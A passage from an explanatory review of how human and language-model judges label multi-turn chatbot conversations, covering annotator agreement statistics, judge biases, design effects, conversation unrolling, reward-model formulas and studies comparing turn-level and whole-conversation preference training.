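The annotators also started from labels a language model supplied and corrected those they thought were wrong. People who see the same suggested label may agree partly because none of them changes it. Kotalawala and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic conversations lack the variety and spontaneity of real ones.

The contradiction research suggests that the drop could be large, since agreement was far lower for models' accidental contradictions than for those that people wrote on purpose. Agreement on the requested-change label may drop less, because real users also ask openly for a different tone. Researchers could test this by having several people label natural conversations, including many with no drift, without showing them suggested labels. They should report agreement on unprompted changes separately, because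 easy cases where the user asked for a new tone could hide disagreement about the rest.

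## Who judges, and how far judges agree

Agreement between annotators depends partly on who they are and what they know about the conversation. For example, an injured runner who asked the chatbot for advice knows what she meant by "week two", while a physiotherapist reading the transcript knows more about how much strain an injury can take. They may choose different answers even if both are careful.

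### What each kind of judge knows

| Judge | Knows best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Participant annotator | What she meant, and whether the answer helped her | Errors on subjects she knows little about; flattery |
| Outside reader | What the transcript contains, with no stake in the answer | Aims and feelings that the user never put into words |
| Expert | Whether advice is correct or breaks a policy | What ordinary users like or dislike |
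| Language model | A wide range of subjects, and it can judge thousands of transcripts cheaply | Which earlier detail matters; faults it shares with the model it is judging |

### The same conversations judged from inside and outside

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared ratings from people who had talked to chatbots with ratings from people who only read the conversations. Each participant had been given an emotion and a situation to act out, and had talked to four older chatbots for six turns each. They rated qualities such as politeness and empathy, then gave an overall rating. For the new experiment, three outside readers answered the same questions about each task.

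The readers' ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32 with the participants'. The readers also agreed little with each other. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, close to the 0 expected by chance. Participants' ratings of the chatbots depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the readers' ratings showed no significant difference.

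Readers and participants agreed more closely on each chatbot's average score, with a correlation of 0.97 across chatbots. The correlation between their rankings of the chatbots was lower, at 0.61, and not statistically significant. Outside readers may therefore be good enough to tell a very good chatbot from a very bad one, but not to find the conversations that users disliked.

GPT-4 agreed with the participants more closely than the human readers did, with a correlation of 0.58 for individual conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu gave it detailed instructions from their earlier work, which may explain part of its advantage. The participants were acting, so the study doesn't show how well anyone can judge a real user's experience from a transcript.

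In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), outside annotators rated how much people enjoyed talking to a robot, and their ratings matched those of many participants. But one participant, who mostly gave the robot practical requests, reported little enjoyment. The annotators rated that conversation higher because the participant laughed off the robot's failures and carried on. A user who thanks a chatbot for a useless answer could similarly mislead someone judging the transcript.

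Adding readers helps with only some of these problems. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023), the participant judged a moderator chatbot, and then four other people read the conversation and answered the same survey. Having four readers can balance out one reader's unusual taste, but they can't report what the participant thought and didn't say.

### Language models as judges

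Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Part of the evidence came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 fixed two-turn conversations. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post and then wants every sentence to start with the letter A. Checking this is much easier than noticing that a running plan conflicts with something the user said two turns earlier.

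The researchers also tested three models for known biases:

- **Order:** The models compared two similar answers, then compared them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. The test was hard because some of the answers were almost indistinguishable.
- **Length:** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9% of the time, and the other two models 91%.
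- **Own answers:** GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

These models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test for order is still useful. Researchers can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

High agreement between language models isn't good evidence that they are right. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of Anthropic's data found that models tended to agree with each other more than people did, which the researchers see as a possible sign of bias and too little diversity. Models may also learn the same mistakes from each other. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversations, describes judge models that agreed over 90% of the time with the model used to train them but were still biased by order and format.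 It also cites evidence that a judge model's reliability can change over successive rounds of an attack on a chatbot.

A model that judges single answers well may be worse at judging whole conversations. Chen and colleagues therefore test judge models on both, using human labels from their InterMT dataset. When the goal is to measure users' experience, their own reports are a better standard than outside readers' labels. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests judge models against participants' reports of how successful their conversations were.

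### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It can look high even when they are guessing, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers and make the same choice 63 times. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. Kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, so their agreement beyond chance is about a quarter of the maximum possible.

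Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common. If two annotators each label 90% of answers safe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A raw agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. Similarly, annotators can reach high raw agreement on rare faults, such as contradictions, by almost never reporting one.

A weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two judgements are. On HelpSteer3's scale, "slightly better" and "better" for the same answer are a small disagreement, while "much better" for opposite answers is a large one.

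### What the published figures mean

| Source | Who judged | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% raw | About 320 comparisons, without the weakest preferences |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students per item | 59% raw; weighted kappa 0.40 | 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with ties allowed |
| Wang and colleagues | Three to five trained annotators per item | Weighted kappa 0.89 | After removing outlying judgements and disputed items |

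The students' 59% agreement can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 63%, because the students had three options and would have agreed less often by chance. If Anthropic's candidates appeared in random order, 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, lower than the students' 0.40.

The 63% figure is also uncertain. With 320 comparisons, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The researchers had chosen which crowdworkers to keep by spot-checking their writing rather than their agreement with others. The low agreement gives little support for the researchers' expectation that good writers would be good judges.

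HelpSteer3's 0.89 comes from much stricter selection. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, then discarded the item if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the average rounds to 2, so the second answer counts as "better". The final data shows three annotators in agreement and omits the two who preferred the first answer. Wang and colleagues attribute their high agreement to this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. The 0.89 therefore describes the cleaned dataset, and agreement between any two of the original annotators was probably lower.

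Filtering can raise measured agreement without changing any judgements. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements from their data, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. Studies should therefore report agreement both before and after filtering.

### Whether agreement falls in later turns

Later turns could be harder to judge, because annotators have more history to remember and the candidate answers may share earlier mistakes. But there is little direct evidence, because annotators in live conversations rarely see the same conversation history after the first turn.

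Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices somewhat more accurately in the first turn, after which its accuracy stayed almost constant. This is indirect evidence that people's choices don't become much more erratic in later turns, because the model's accuracy would then probably have fallen steadily. However, short histories may also have been easier for the model to process, and it could learn crowdworkers' shared bad habits as well as their good judgement.

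HelpSteer3 would allow a more direct test, because several people judged the last turn of each conversation and the conversations differ in length. Researchers would need the unfiltered judgements and should compare similar tasks, since long conversations may cover different subjects from short ones.

### Disagreement as error or as real difference

Wang and colleagues treat large disagreements as a sign that an item is too subjective or that annotators missed something important. This makes sense when one answer contains a bug or ignores the doctor's ban, but less so when the runner's two plans are equally safe and one is gentler, because people can reasonably prefer either.

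Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge answers to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, to preserve differences between judges. Ten people still give only a rough estimate of a wider population's preferences. If seven of ten prefer the same answer, and they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that prefers it runs from about 40% to 89%.

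Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more judgements per conversation. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers in conversations of up to five turns. Raters then saw the whole conversation and judged the chatbot's last answer for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. DICES has two parts:

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
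| Raters | 123 in the United States, 104 after quality checks | 173 in the United States and India, before quality checks |
| Judgements per conversation | 104 after quality checks | 60–70 |
| Who rated what | Every rater judged every conversation | Each rater judged some of the conversations |

In DICES-350, experts in online safety also labelled each conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations, with only the expert considering the answer unsafe in 30% and only the crowd in 4%. The experts also write rating guidelines, so they may know of risks and policies that other people don't. But we can't tell from these figures who was right. A company that trained a chatbot only on expert labels would probably make it more cautious than most of these raters wanted.

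The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions, so the way they combined each rater's answers doesn't explain the crowd's leniency. A third of all verdicts were unsafe, but a majority vote hides most of these. It also makes a small panel's label depend partly on who happens to be on the panel. If 30% of people consider an answer unsafe, a random panel of three will have an unsafe majority 22% of the time, and a panel of five 16% of the time.

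Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as diversity, rather than assuming they are bias to be removed. When they compared agreement within ethnic groups, the result depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most when measured by inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular label. They acknowledge that it is still hard to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes, poor task design and bad items.

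One way to separate stable differences between annotators from noise is to have the same people judge the same answers again. If they agree with their own earlier choices 90% of the time and with each other 63% of the time, most of the disagreement between them probably reflects stable differences. If both figures are about 63%, the disagreement is more likely to be noise.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students' direct choices matched their own separate ratings 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between different students. The gap in kappa was somewhat larger, at 0.50 against 0.40. These results are discouraging about students' consistency, but the change of format may have lowered their agreement with themselves, so a proper test should repeat exactly the same task.

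### Whether there was a preference to measure

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should ask this question before deciding how to combine people's choices. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard name for training on human preferences. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, which found that people's answers to the same political question often changed almost randomly over time. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

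The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM's 1-to-100 scores. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
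| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the score cautiously |
| Measurement fault | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

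They propose four tests of whether a preference is stable:

- **Time:** Does the annotator give the same judgement in a later session?
- **Wording:** Does the judgement survive a rewording that keeps the meaning?
- **Order:** Does it stay the same when the candidates swap places?
- **Related items:** Does the annotator take a similar position on other items that involve the same value?

These tests can't detect annotators who consistently interpret an instruction differently from one another. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Researchers have to interview annotators or compare patterns across groups to find such differences.

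The researchers selected the 44 cases only from inconsistent scores, so the cases don't show that 57% of all preference data is meaningless. In 20% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items judged by the same PRISM participant, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. PRISM participants score an answer next to other candidates, so a plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside a warmer one. In a later turn, the conversation history could also change the right score. A repeated item in a multi-turn study therefore needs the same history and the same candidates.

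Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

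That result is important if inconsistent annotators really are more permissive, because filtering by consistency could favour strict annotators over careful ones. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Researchers could check this by comparing annotators with similar average ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that better statistical models could account for the noise. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a missing preference needs a different remedy from a badly worded question. Another is that errors average out in large datasets, which is true only if the errors don't lean in one direction. The researchers also reject inattention as the full explanation, because inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks.

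They answer the objection that these tests cost too much by saying that researchers can repeat just a small share of items. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. Their evidence is a good reason to include repeated items but a much weaker reason to delete people's judgements.

### Why four comparisons aren't four independent ones

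The comparisons in one conversation share an annotator, a topic and much of their history. If the runner picks the gentler plan in turn 1, she will probably prefer gentle answers in turns 2 and 3 too, so her later choices add less information than choices by new people in new conversations.

The design effect, a standard correction in survey research, estimates how much less. For groups of equal size, it is:

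design effect = 1 + (comparisons per group − 1) × correlation within the group

Suppose researchers want to know how often people prefer the longer answer. A correlation of 0 means that a choice in one turn doesn't help predict the choices in others, while a correlation of 1 means that someone who picks the longer answer once picks it every time. Anthropic's data has four comparisons per conversation. If the correlation were, say, 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and a dataset of 40,000 comparisons would give about as much information as 40,000 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21,000 independent ones.

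The same person also judges many conversations. Even a weak correlation within each annotator can have a larger effect, because the groups are bigger.

| Group | Comparisons per group | Assumed correlation | Design effect | Independent comparisons equivalent to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | About 21,000 |
| Annotator with Community Alignment's median workload | 67 | 0.05 | 4.3 | About 9,300 |
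| Very active annotator | 1,000 | 0.05 | 51 | About 785 |

Researchers who need precise percentages should recruit more annotators before asking existing annotators for more conversations. When they calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, they should resample annotators, keeping each person's conversations together. Resampling single comparisons would make the results look too certain.

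### Practical checks on annotators

Researchers can test whether annotators are consistent by saving a conversation history with its candidate answers and showing it to the same annotator again a few days later, with the answers in a different order. This works better than repeating a question in a live conversation, where the annotator would write new messages and get new answers. A few repeated items per person can give a reasonable estimate of consistency for the whole group, but not for each individual.

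After the annotator chooses, the interface can check whether they read the conversation by asking a multiple-choice question about an earlier turn. With four options, someone who guesses has a 25% chance of passing one question but less than a 2% chance of passing three. In live conversations, participants write the user's messages themselves, so questions about the assistant's earlier answers are a better test.

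**Time per turn.** DICES raters took a median of 120 seconds per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that time, and examined the ratings of unusually fast raters. They also removed people who gave every conversation the same label. In a multi-turn task, comparing times for the same turn and similar answer lengths is fairer, because participants already know the history by turn 4. A fast choice can be correct if one candidate is plainly bad, so fast responses should be reviewed rather than automatically removed.

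Community Alignment's reviewers rated the written reasons from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. In the dataset's main phase, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices. For later turns, reviewers could also check whether the reason fits the conversation history. "Clear and detailed" would suit almost any answer, while "it remembered that I can't run" shows that the annotator considered what they had said in turn 2. Reviewers should judge whether a reason supports the choice, even if they would have chosen differently.

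Readers who pass such checks can still disagree. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of their readers' assignments for reasons such as suspicious completion times and contradictory answers, and the remaining readers still agreed only slightly. Projects that want to preserve real differences should avoid removing people just because they often disagree with the majority, since that would raise the agreement figure by discarding the opinions the project set out to collect.

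## Turning the choices into training data

Before developers can train a model on annotators' choices, they have to split each conversation into one example per turn. Most then train a reward model to predict which answer people chose. This works well for learning which answer people prefer at a given turn, but less well for learning which answer leads to a good conversation.

### From one conversation to four examples

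Suppose an annotator chose between two candidate answers in each of the first four turns of the runner's conversation, and the conversation always continued from the preferred answer. These choices give four training examples.

| Example | History | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for a 10 km plan | A gradual plan | A plan with a run every day |
| 2 | All of turn 1, and the news of the doctor's ban | Advice to rest | Tips for running with less pain |
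| 3 | All of turns 1 and 2, and the request for week two | Gentle exercise to check with the doctor | A normal week with three runs |
| 4 | All of turns 1 to 3, and the argument for a short jog | Advice to ask the doctor about swimming | "A slow 2 km can't hurt" |

Developers call this unrolling the conversation. Each history stops at the user's latest message, because the assistant answers in turn 3 before the user writes the message for turn 4. With four candidates and one favourite per turn, the same conversation would give twelve pairs instead of four.

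Lambert warns that careless unrolling can bias the training data. One likely reason is that longer conversations produce more examples. A ten-turn conversation gives five times as many as a two-turn one, so annotators who chat longer and problems that take more turns to solve get more weight. Developers can correct this by dividing each example's weight by the number of turns in its conversation, or by sampling the same number of turns from every conversation. Neither method makes examples from the same conversation independent of each other.

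### Why the loss leaves out earlier turns

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on a training example, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. When developers train a chat model to write the preferred answers, they normally calculate the loss only on the answer at the end of each example. The model still reads the conversation before that answer, but developers mask it, which means the model gets no penalty for failing to predict those words.

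Without masking, the chat model would also learn to write the user's messages. Early answers would get too much weight, since the answer from turn 1 appears in all four examples and the answer from turn 4 in only one. The history may also contain answers the model should not imitate. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so a model trained on the histories would learn to write harmful answers.

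A textbook chapter published by Manning describes two common ways to mask a conversation when training on written examples. One calculates the loss on only the last answer, and the other calculates it on every assistant answer. The second is efficient if all the answers are good, but unsuitable if the conversation sometimes continued from a rejected answer.

Masking matters less in direct preference optimisation. Both answers in a pair follow the same history, so the history adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

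### Splitting the data by conversation

Developers keep some examples out of training to test the model on them later. They should put each whole conversation in either the training set or the test set, because later examples reveal which answers won earlier turns. Suppose the comparison from turn 2 is in the test set and the one from turn 3 is in the training set. The history in turn 3 includes the answer that won turn 2, so a model that remembers this text could pick the winner without judging either answer.

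Bai and colleagues split their data once, with 95% for training and 5% for testing. If a developer assigned individual comparisons at random in those proportions, a test comparison from a four-turn conversation would almost always have another comparison from the same conversation in the training set (1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%). The test score would probably be too high.

Assigning whole conversations to either the training set or the test set isn't always enough. In Community Alignment, many annotators judged the same answers to the same opening prompt, so developers who want to test a model on new prompts must keep all conversations that open with the same prompt in the same set. To test whether the model can predict the choices of new people, they must keep all of each annotator's conversations in the same set.

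### The reward-model formula

The usual formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(*a* beats *b* | *h*) = σ(*r*(*h*, *a*) − *r*(*h*, *b*))

- *h* is the history, including the user's latest message.
- *a* and *b* are two candidates for the next answer.
- *r*(*h*, *a*) is the score the reward model gives answer *a* after history *h*, and *r*(*h*, *b*) is the score it gives *b*.
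- P(*a* beats *b* | *h*) is the predicted probability that an annotator who has seen *h* will choose *a* over *b*.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant e is about 2.718.

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

For each comparison, the loss is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower, so confident mistakes change the model most.

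Bai and colleagues checked these probabilities against crowdworkers' choices. The probabilities from reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very accurate, so answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning won about 73% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly underconfident.

The reward model predicts a choice using only the difference between the two answers' scores. If it added 5 points to the score of every possible answer in turn 4, its predictions for that turn would stay the same. The training data also contains no comparisons between answers that follow different histories, so a higher score in turn 4 than in turn 2 is weak evidence that the assistant's answers improved.

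### When the better answer leads to a worse conversation

The annotator's choice records which answer looks better at that point in the conversation. Suppose that in one candidate answer for turn 1, the chatbot guesses how fit the runner is and writes a plan immediately. In the other, it asks how much she runs and whether she has any injuries. Annotators prefer the guess 60 to 40 because it gives her what she asked for. To predict this split, the reward model must score the guess higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 points, so a chat model trained to get high scores will learn to guess.

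Suppose the runner gets a usable plan in 40% of conversations after the guess and 80% after the question. A judge compares one complete conversation of each kind. If the two outcomes are independent, there are four possibilities.

| After the quick guess | After the clarifying question | Chance | Wins for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends badly | Ends well | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 48% |
| Ends well | Ends well | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | 16% |
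| Ends badly | Ends badly | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | 6% |
| Ends well | Ends badly | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **70%** |

The two middle rows are ties, which count as half a win for each answer. The clarifying question wins 70% of the time, although it lost 40 to 60 when annotators saw only the next answer.

The result depends partly on how judges choose when both conversations end equally well or badly. If they always preferred the quick guess in these ties, perhaps because it saved time, the question would win only 48% of the time. But it wins overall as long as judges choose it in at least 5% of the ties.

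Adding up the reward model's scores over all the turns doesn't reliably solve the problem, because scores from different histories have no common zero point. The formula works equally well for comparisons between whole conversations, so it isn't the source of the problem. Annotators could prefer the question in turn 1 if they foresaw its benefits, but they would have to guess what the user will reply and how well the assistant will use the reply.

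### Comparing whole conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, used the same example of a clarifying question to argue for comparing whole conversations. Reinforcement learning researchers had already compared complete sequences of actions, and Lang and colleagues applied the idea to language models that talk with a user. They proved that an idealised version of their training method, MTPO, converges to a model that no other model would beat in such comparisons, after accounting for a penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

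The researchers tested the method with a simulated teacher and student. The student learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion, but the teacher isn't told which. A language model, Gemini Ultra, chose the better of two complete lessons. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on turn-level choices, in which a language model compared two possible answers by their likely effect on the whole conversation.

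With the same standard training method, the teacher trained on whole lessons beat the one trained on single turns in 55% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and in 82% when they had 3 billion. A teacher trained with a version of MTPO beat the single-turn teacher in 72% of comparisons at the smaller size and in more than 90% at the larger size.

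These are large gains, but the task favours the method because the teacher has to find out something about the student before it can teach well. The lessons were judged by Gemini Ultra, with no human judges, and Gemini Ultra had also supplied the whole-lesson preferences used for training. Both models are tiny by current standards.

Most of the work in this method is reading. An annotator who chooses between two candidate answers in each of four turns reads eight answers and records four choices. Comparing two whole four-turn conversations also requires reading eight answers, but it produces only one choice, which doesn't identify which answer made the difference.

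A participant who had both conversations would use what they learned in the first one in the second, so projects will mostly need outside readers, who can miss what the user wanted.

Several later methods also train on whole conversations or tasks. *Beyond Single-Turn* lists DMPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation to multi-turn tasks, as well as M-DPO and M-KTO.

### Looking ahead with simulated users

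Another approach still compares two possible next answers, but by how the conversation ends after each one. A simulated user continues the conversation with the assistant several times from each answer, and a judge evaluates the endings. The answer that leads to better endings becomes the preferred one.

This takes a lot of computing, because ten continuations of three turns for each of two candidates add 60 turns to a single comparison. The result is still imprecise: in the runner's example, the true difference between the question and the guess is 40 percentage points, but with ten continuations each, the standard error of the measured difference is 20 points. Detecting smaller differences would take many more continuations. Simulated users are also often more cooperative than real people, so they may answer a clarifying question that would make a real user give up.

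Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in their teaching experiment. They continued the lesson from both candidate answers and had a language model choose the better complete lesson. Under the same standard training method, a teacher trained on these choices won 48.5% of comparisons against one trained on ordinary turn-level choices, and 41% against one trained on whole lessons. A different language model, Flan-T5 XL, judged these comparisons.

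Looking ahead therefore didn't help in this test, even though the task rewards planning. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of where an answer leads become wrong as training changes the teacher. For example, a clarifying question becomes more useful once the assistant has learned to use the reply. To keep the estimates accurate, developers would have to repeat the simulations during training, which adds to the cost.

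### Building a worse conversation on purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, consider human comparisons of long conversations too expensive to collect on a large scale. They point out that in most preference datasets the two sides of a pair differ only in the last answer, so a reward model gets little practice in judging whole conversations. Their method creates pairs that differ over several turns:

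1. Take the beginning of an existing conversation and make two copies.
2. Have one language model play the user and another the assistant, and continue both copies for up to five turns.
3. In one copy, the assistant answers normally.
4. In the other, it privately changes each user message into a related request and answers that instead. The changed request doesn't appear in the saved conversation.
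5. Label the first conversation as preferred and the second as rejected.

If the runner asks for week two, the assistant in the second copy might write a good answer about choosing running shoes.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a test consisting mainly of single-turn comparisons, was 87.2%, compared with 85.7% for a reward model trained only on the existing pairs. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

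Each reward model then guided three-turn conversations by choosing the best of two, four or eight candidate answers at every turn. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generally preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC reward model, and the MUSIC model's lead tended to grow with the number of candidates.

The result is promising, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the extra training conversations, so the reward model may have learned to favour Gemini's style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using language models can introduce such biases. They also didn't test a reward model trained with 31,000 extra ordinary pairs, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

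MUSIC also doesn't solve the problem of the clarifying question, because its preferred conversation is meant to be better at every turn, while a clarifying question looks worse at first and helps later. An assistant that answers the wrong request is also easy to spot from a single turn. To train a reward model to detect faults that exist only across turns, developers would need other contrasts, such as an assistant whose answers are each reasonable but contradict one another.

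### What accuracy by turn can't show

Bai and colleagues trained reward models that were about equally accurate in every turn after the first. This means a model trained on turn-level choices can keep predicting such choices as conversations get longer, at least up to the lengths in their data.

However, a model could achieve this without learning how conversations develop. In the runner's example, it could correctly predict that annotators prefer the quick guess 60 to 40 and still steer the assistant towards the worse conversation. Its accuracy would be only 60%, the highest possible when annotators split 60 to 40.

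The model's accuracy can stay constant across turns even if it ignores the history, because one answer may be clearly better written in most late turns. Developers can test this by replacing the earlier turns with those from another conversation and keeping the user's latest message. If accuracy hardly falls, either the model ignores the earlier turns or few comparisons in the test depend on them. A small set of pairs like those in turn 3, where the better answer depends on the doctor's ban, would help distinguish these explanations.

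### Whether multi-turn examples improve chat models

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from multi-turn histories. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model by direct preference optimisation on pairs with either single-turn or multi-turn histories. Language models wrote and scored all the candidate answers. Multi-turn histories raised the score for the second turn of MT-Bench by 0.7, a gain the researchers call marginal, and did not improve scores on single-turn tests. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, but the paper converts scores to 100 points for its averages and doesn't specify which scale the 0.7 is on.

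Some of the histories were also so poor that a model couldn't learn much from them about following a conversation. In an example from the paper, a user twice asks for a summary of a marketing method, and each time the assistant replies that it likes fresh lemon juice.

The quality of the answers had a much larger effect. When the gaps between the two answers were similar, pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 gave results 9.4 points better on average than pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. Gaps of 2 or 3 points worked better than larger or smaller ones. The effect of quality is a reason to be careful with late turns, where both candidates may repeat an earlier mistake and the preferred one may still be bad.

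In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between single-turn and multi-turn ability more directly. They gave each model the same self-contained request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation on a related subject. GPT-4.1 then chose the better of the two answers, so a model that answers equally well in both situations would score 50%.

| Model | How often its answer in the conversation won |
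|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% |

Newer models have replaced these, but the range suggests that good single-turn answers don't guarantee equally good answers later in a conversation. A lower score doesn't always mean the user got a worse answer, though. After several turns on one subject, an assistant may sensibly leave out what it has already explained, and a judge could mark it down for being less complete.

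Graf and colleagues then added about 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations to the preference training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Language models wrote the added user messages, and the researchers treated a stronger model's answer as preferred over a weaker model's. They also cut the conversations to different lengths to check whether the extra turns mattered.

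| Extra training data | How often the answer in the conversation won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Conversations cut to one turn | 38.9% |
| Cut to two turns | 41.6% |
| Cut to four turns | 42.9% |
| Up to eight turns | 40.9% |

The one-turn version produced about two thirds of the gain from the full conversations, so having more chat data accounted for much of the improvement. Longer histories seem to have helped a little more, but each figure comes from a single run. Against fixed answers from GPT-4, the model won 38–39% of the time with all four versions, compared with 37% without extra data. Using 20,000 conversations raised this to 43%, so the amount of data mattered too.

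Training directly on the written answers gave a bigger improvement, from 30.1% to 42.9% with 10,000 conversations. But it also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test (from 66.7% to 61.4%) and an instruction-following test (from 81.3% to 76.7%). Preference training had little effect on either score.

### Why the findings differ

These studies look contradictory mainly because they tested different abilities. Bai and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts the next choice, which doesn't require planning. He and colleagues relied mostly on single-turn tests, where better use of the history can't raise the score. Graf and colleagues designed a test to reveal any loss of quality in conversation, and they used a model whose earlier training data was mostly single-turn, which left more room for improvement. But the final requests in their test never depend on the history,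 so the test measures whether a conversation distracts the model, not whether the model remembers the doctor's ban.

Lang and colleagues found the largest benefit in a task where the assistant must learn about the user before it can help. Whole-conversation comparisons probably help less with requests like "translate this sentence", where the next answer is usually all that matters. For most projects, it makes sense to collect turn-level choices by default and reserve the more expensive whole-conversation judgements for tasks such as coaching, teaching and planning.

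The studies also differ in where their preferences came from. People made the choices in Bai and colleagues' data, while the other four studies used language models to judge answers or assumed that one answer was better. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model twice, once on people's turn-level choices and once on their choices between whole conversations, with equal annotation time for each. New users would then talk to both versions about their own problems and report whether they got what they needed.

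## What the data can and cannot show about behaviour over time

Researchers can learn little from turn-level choices about whether a chatbot gets worse in a long conversation, or whether someone who has used it for a month is better off. They need other study designs to answer those questions.

### Which design answers which question

The table compares six designs. In choose-and-continue, annotators pick an answer and the conversation continues from it, as in most of the datasets described so far. With fixed histories, researchers give several models the same saved conversation. In random branching, the conversation continues from answers picked at random. Usage logs record ordinary conversations, and in follow-up studies researchers return to the same people after weeks or months.

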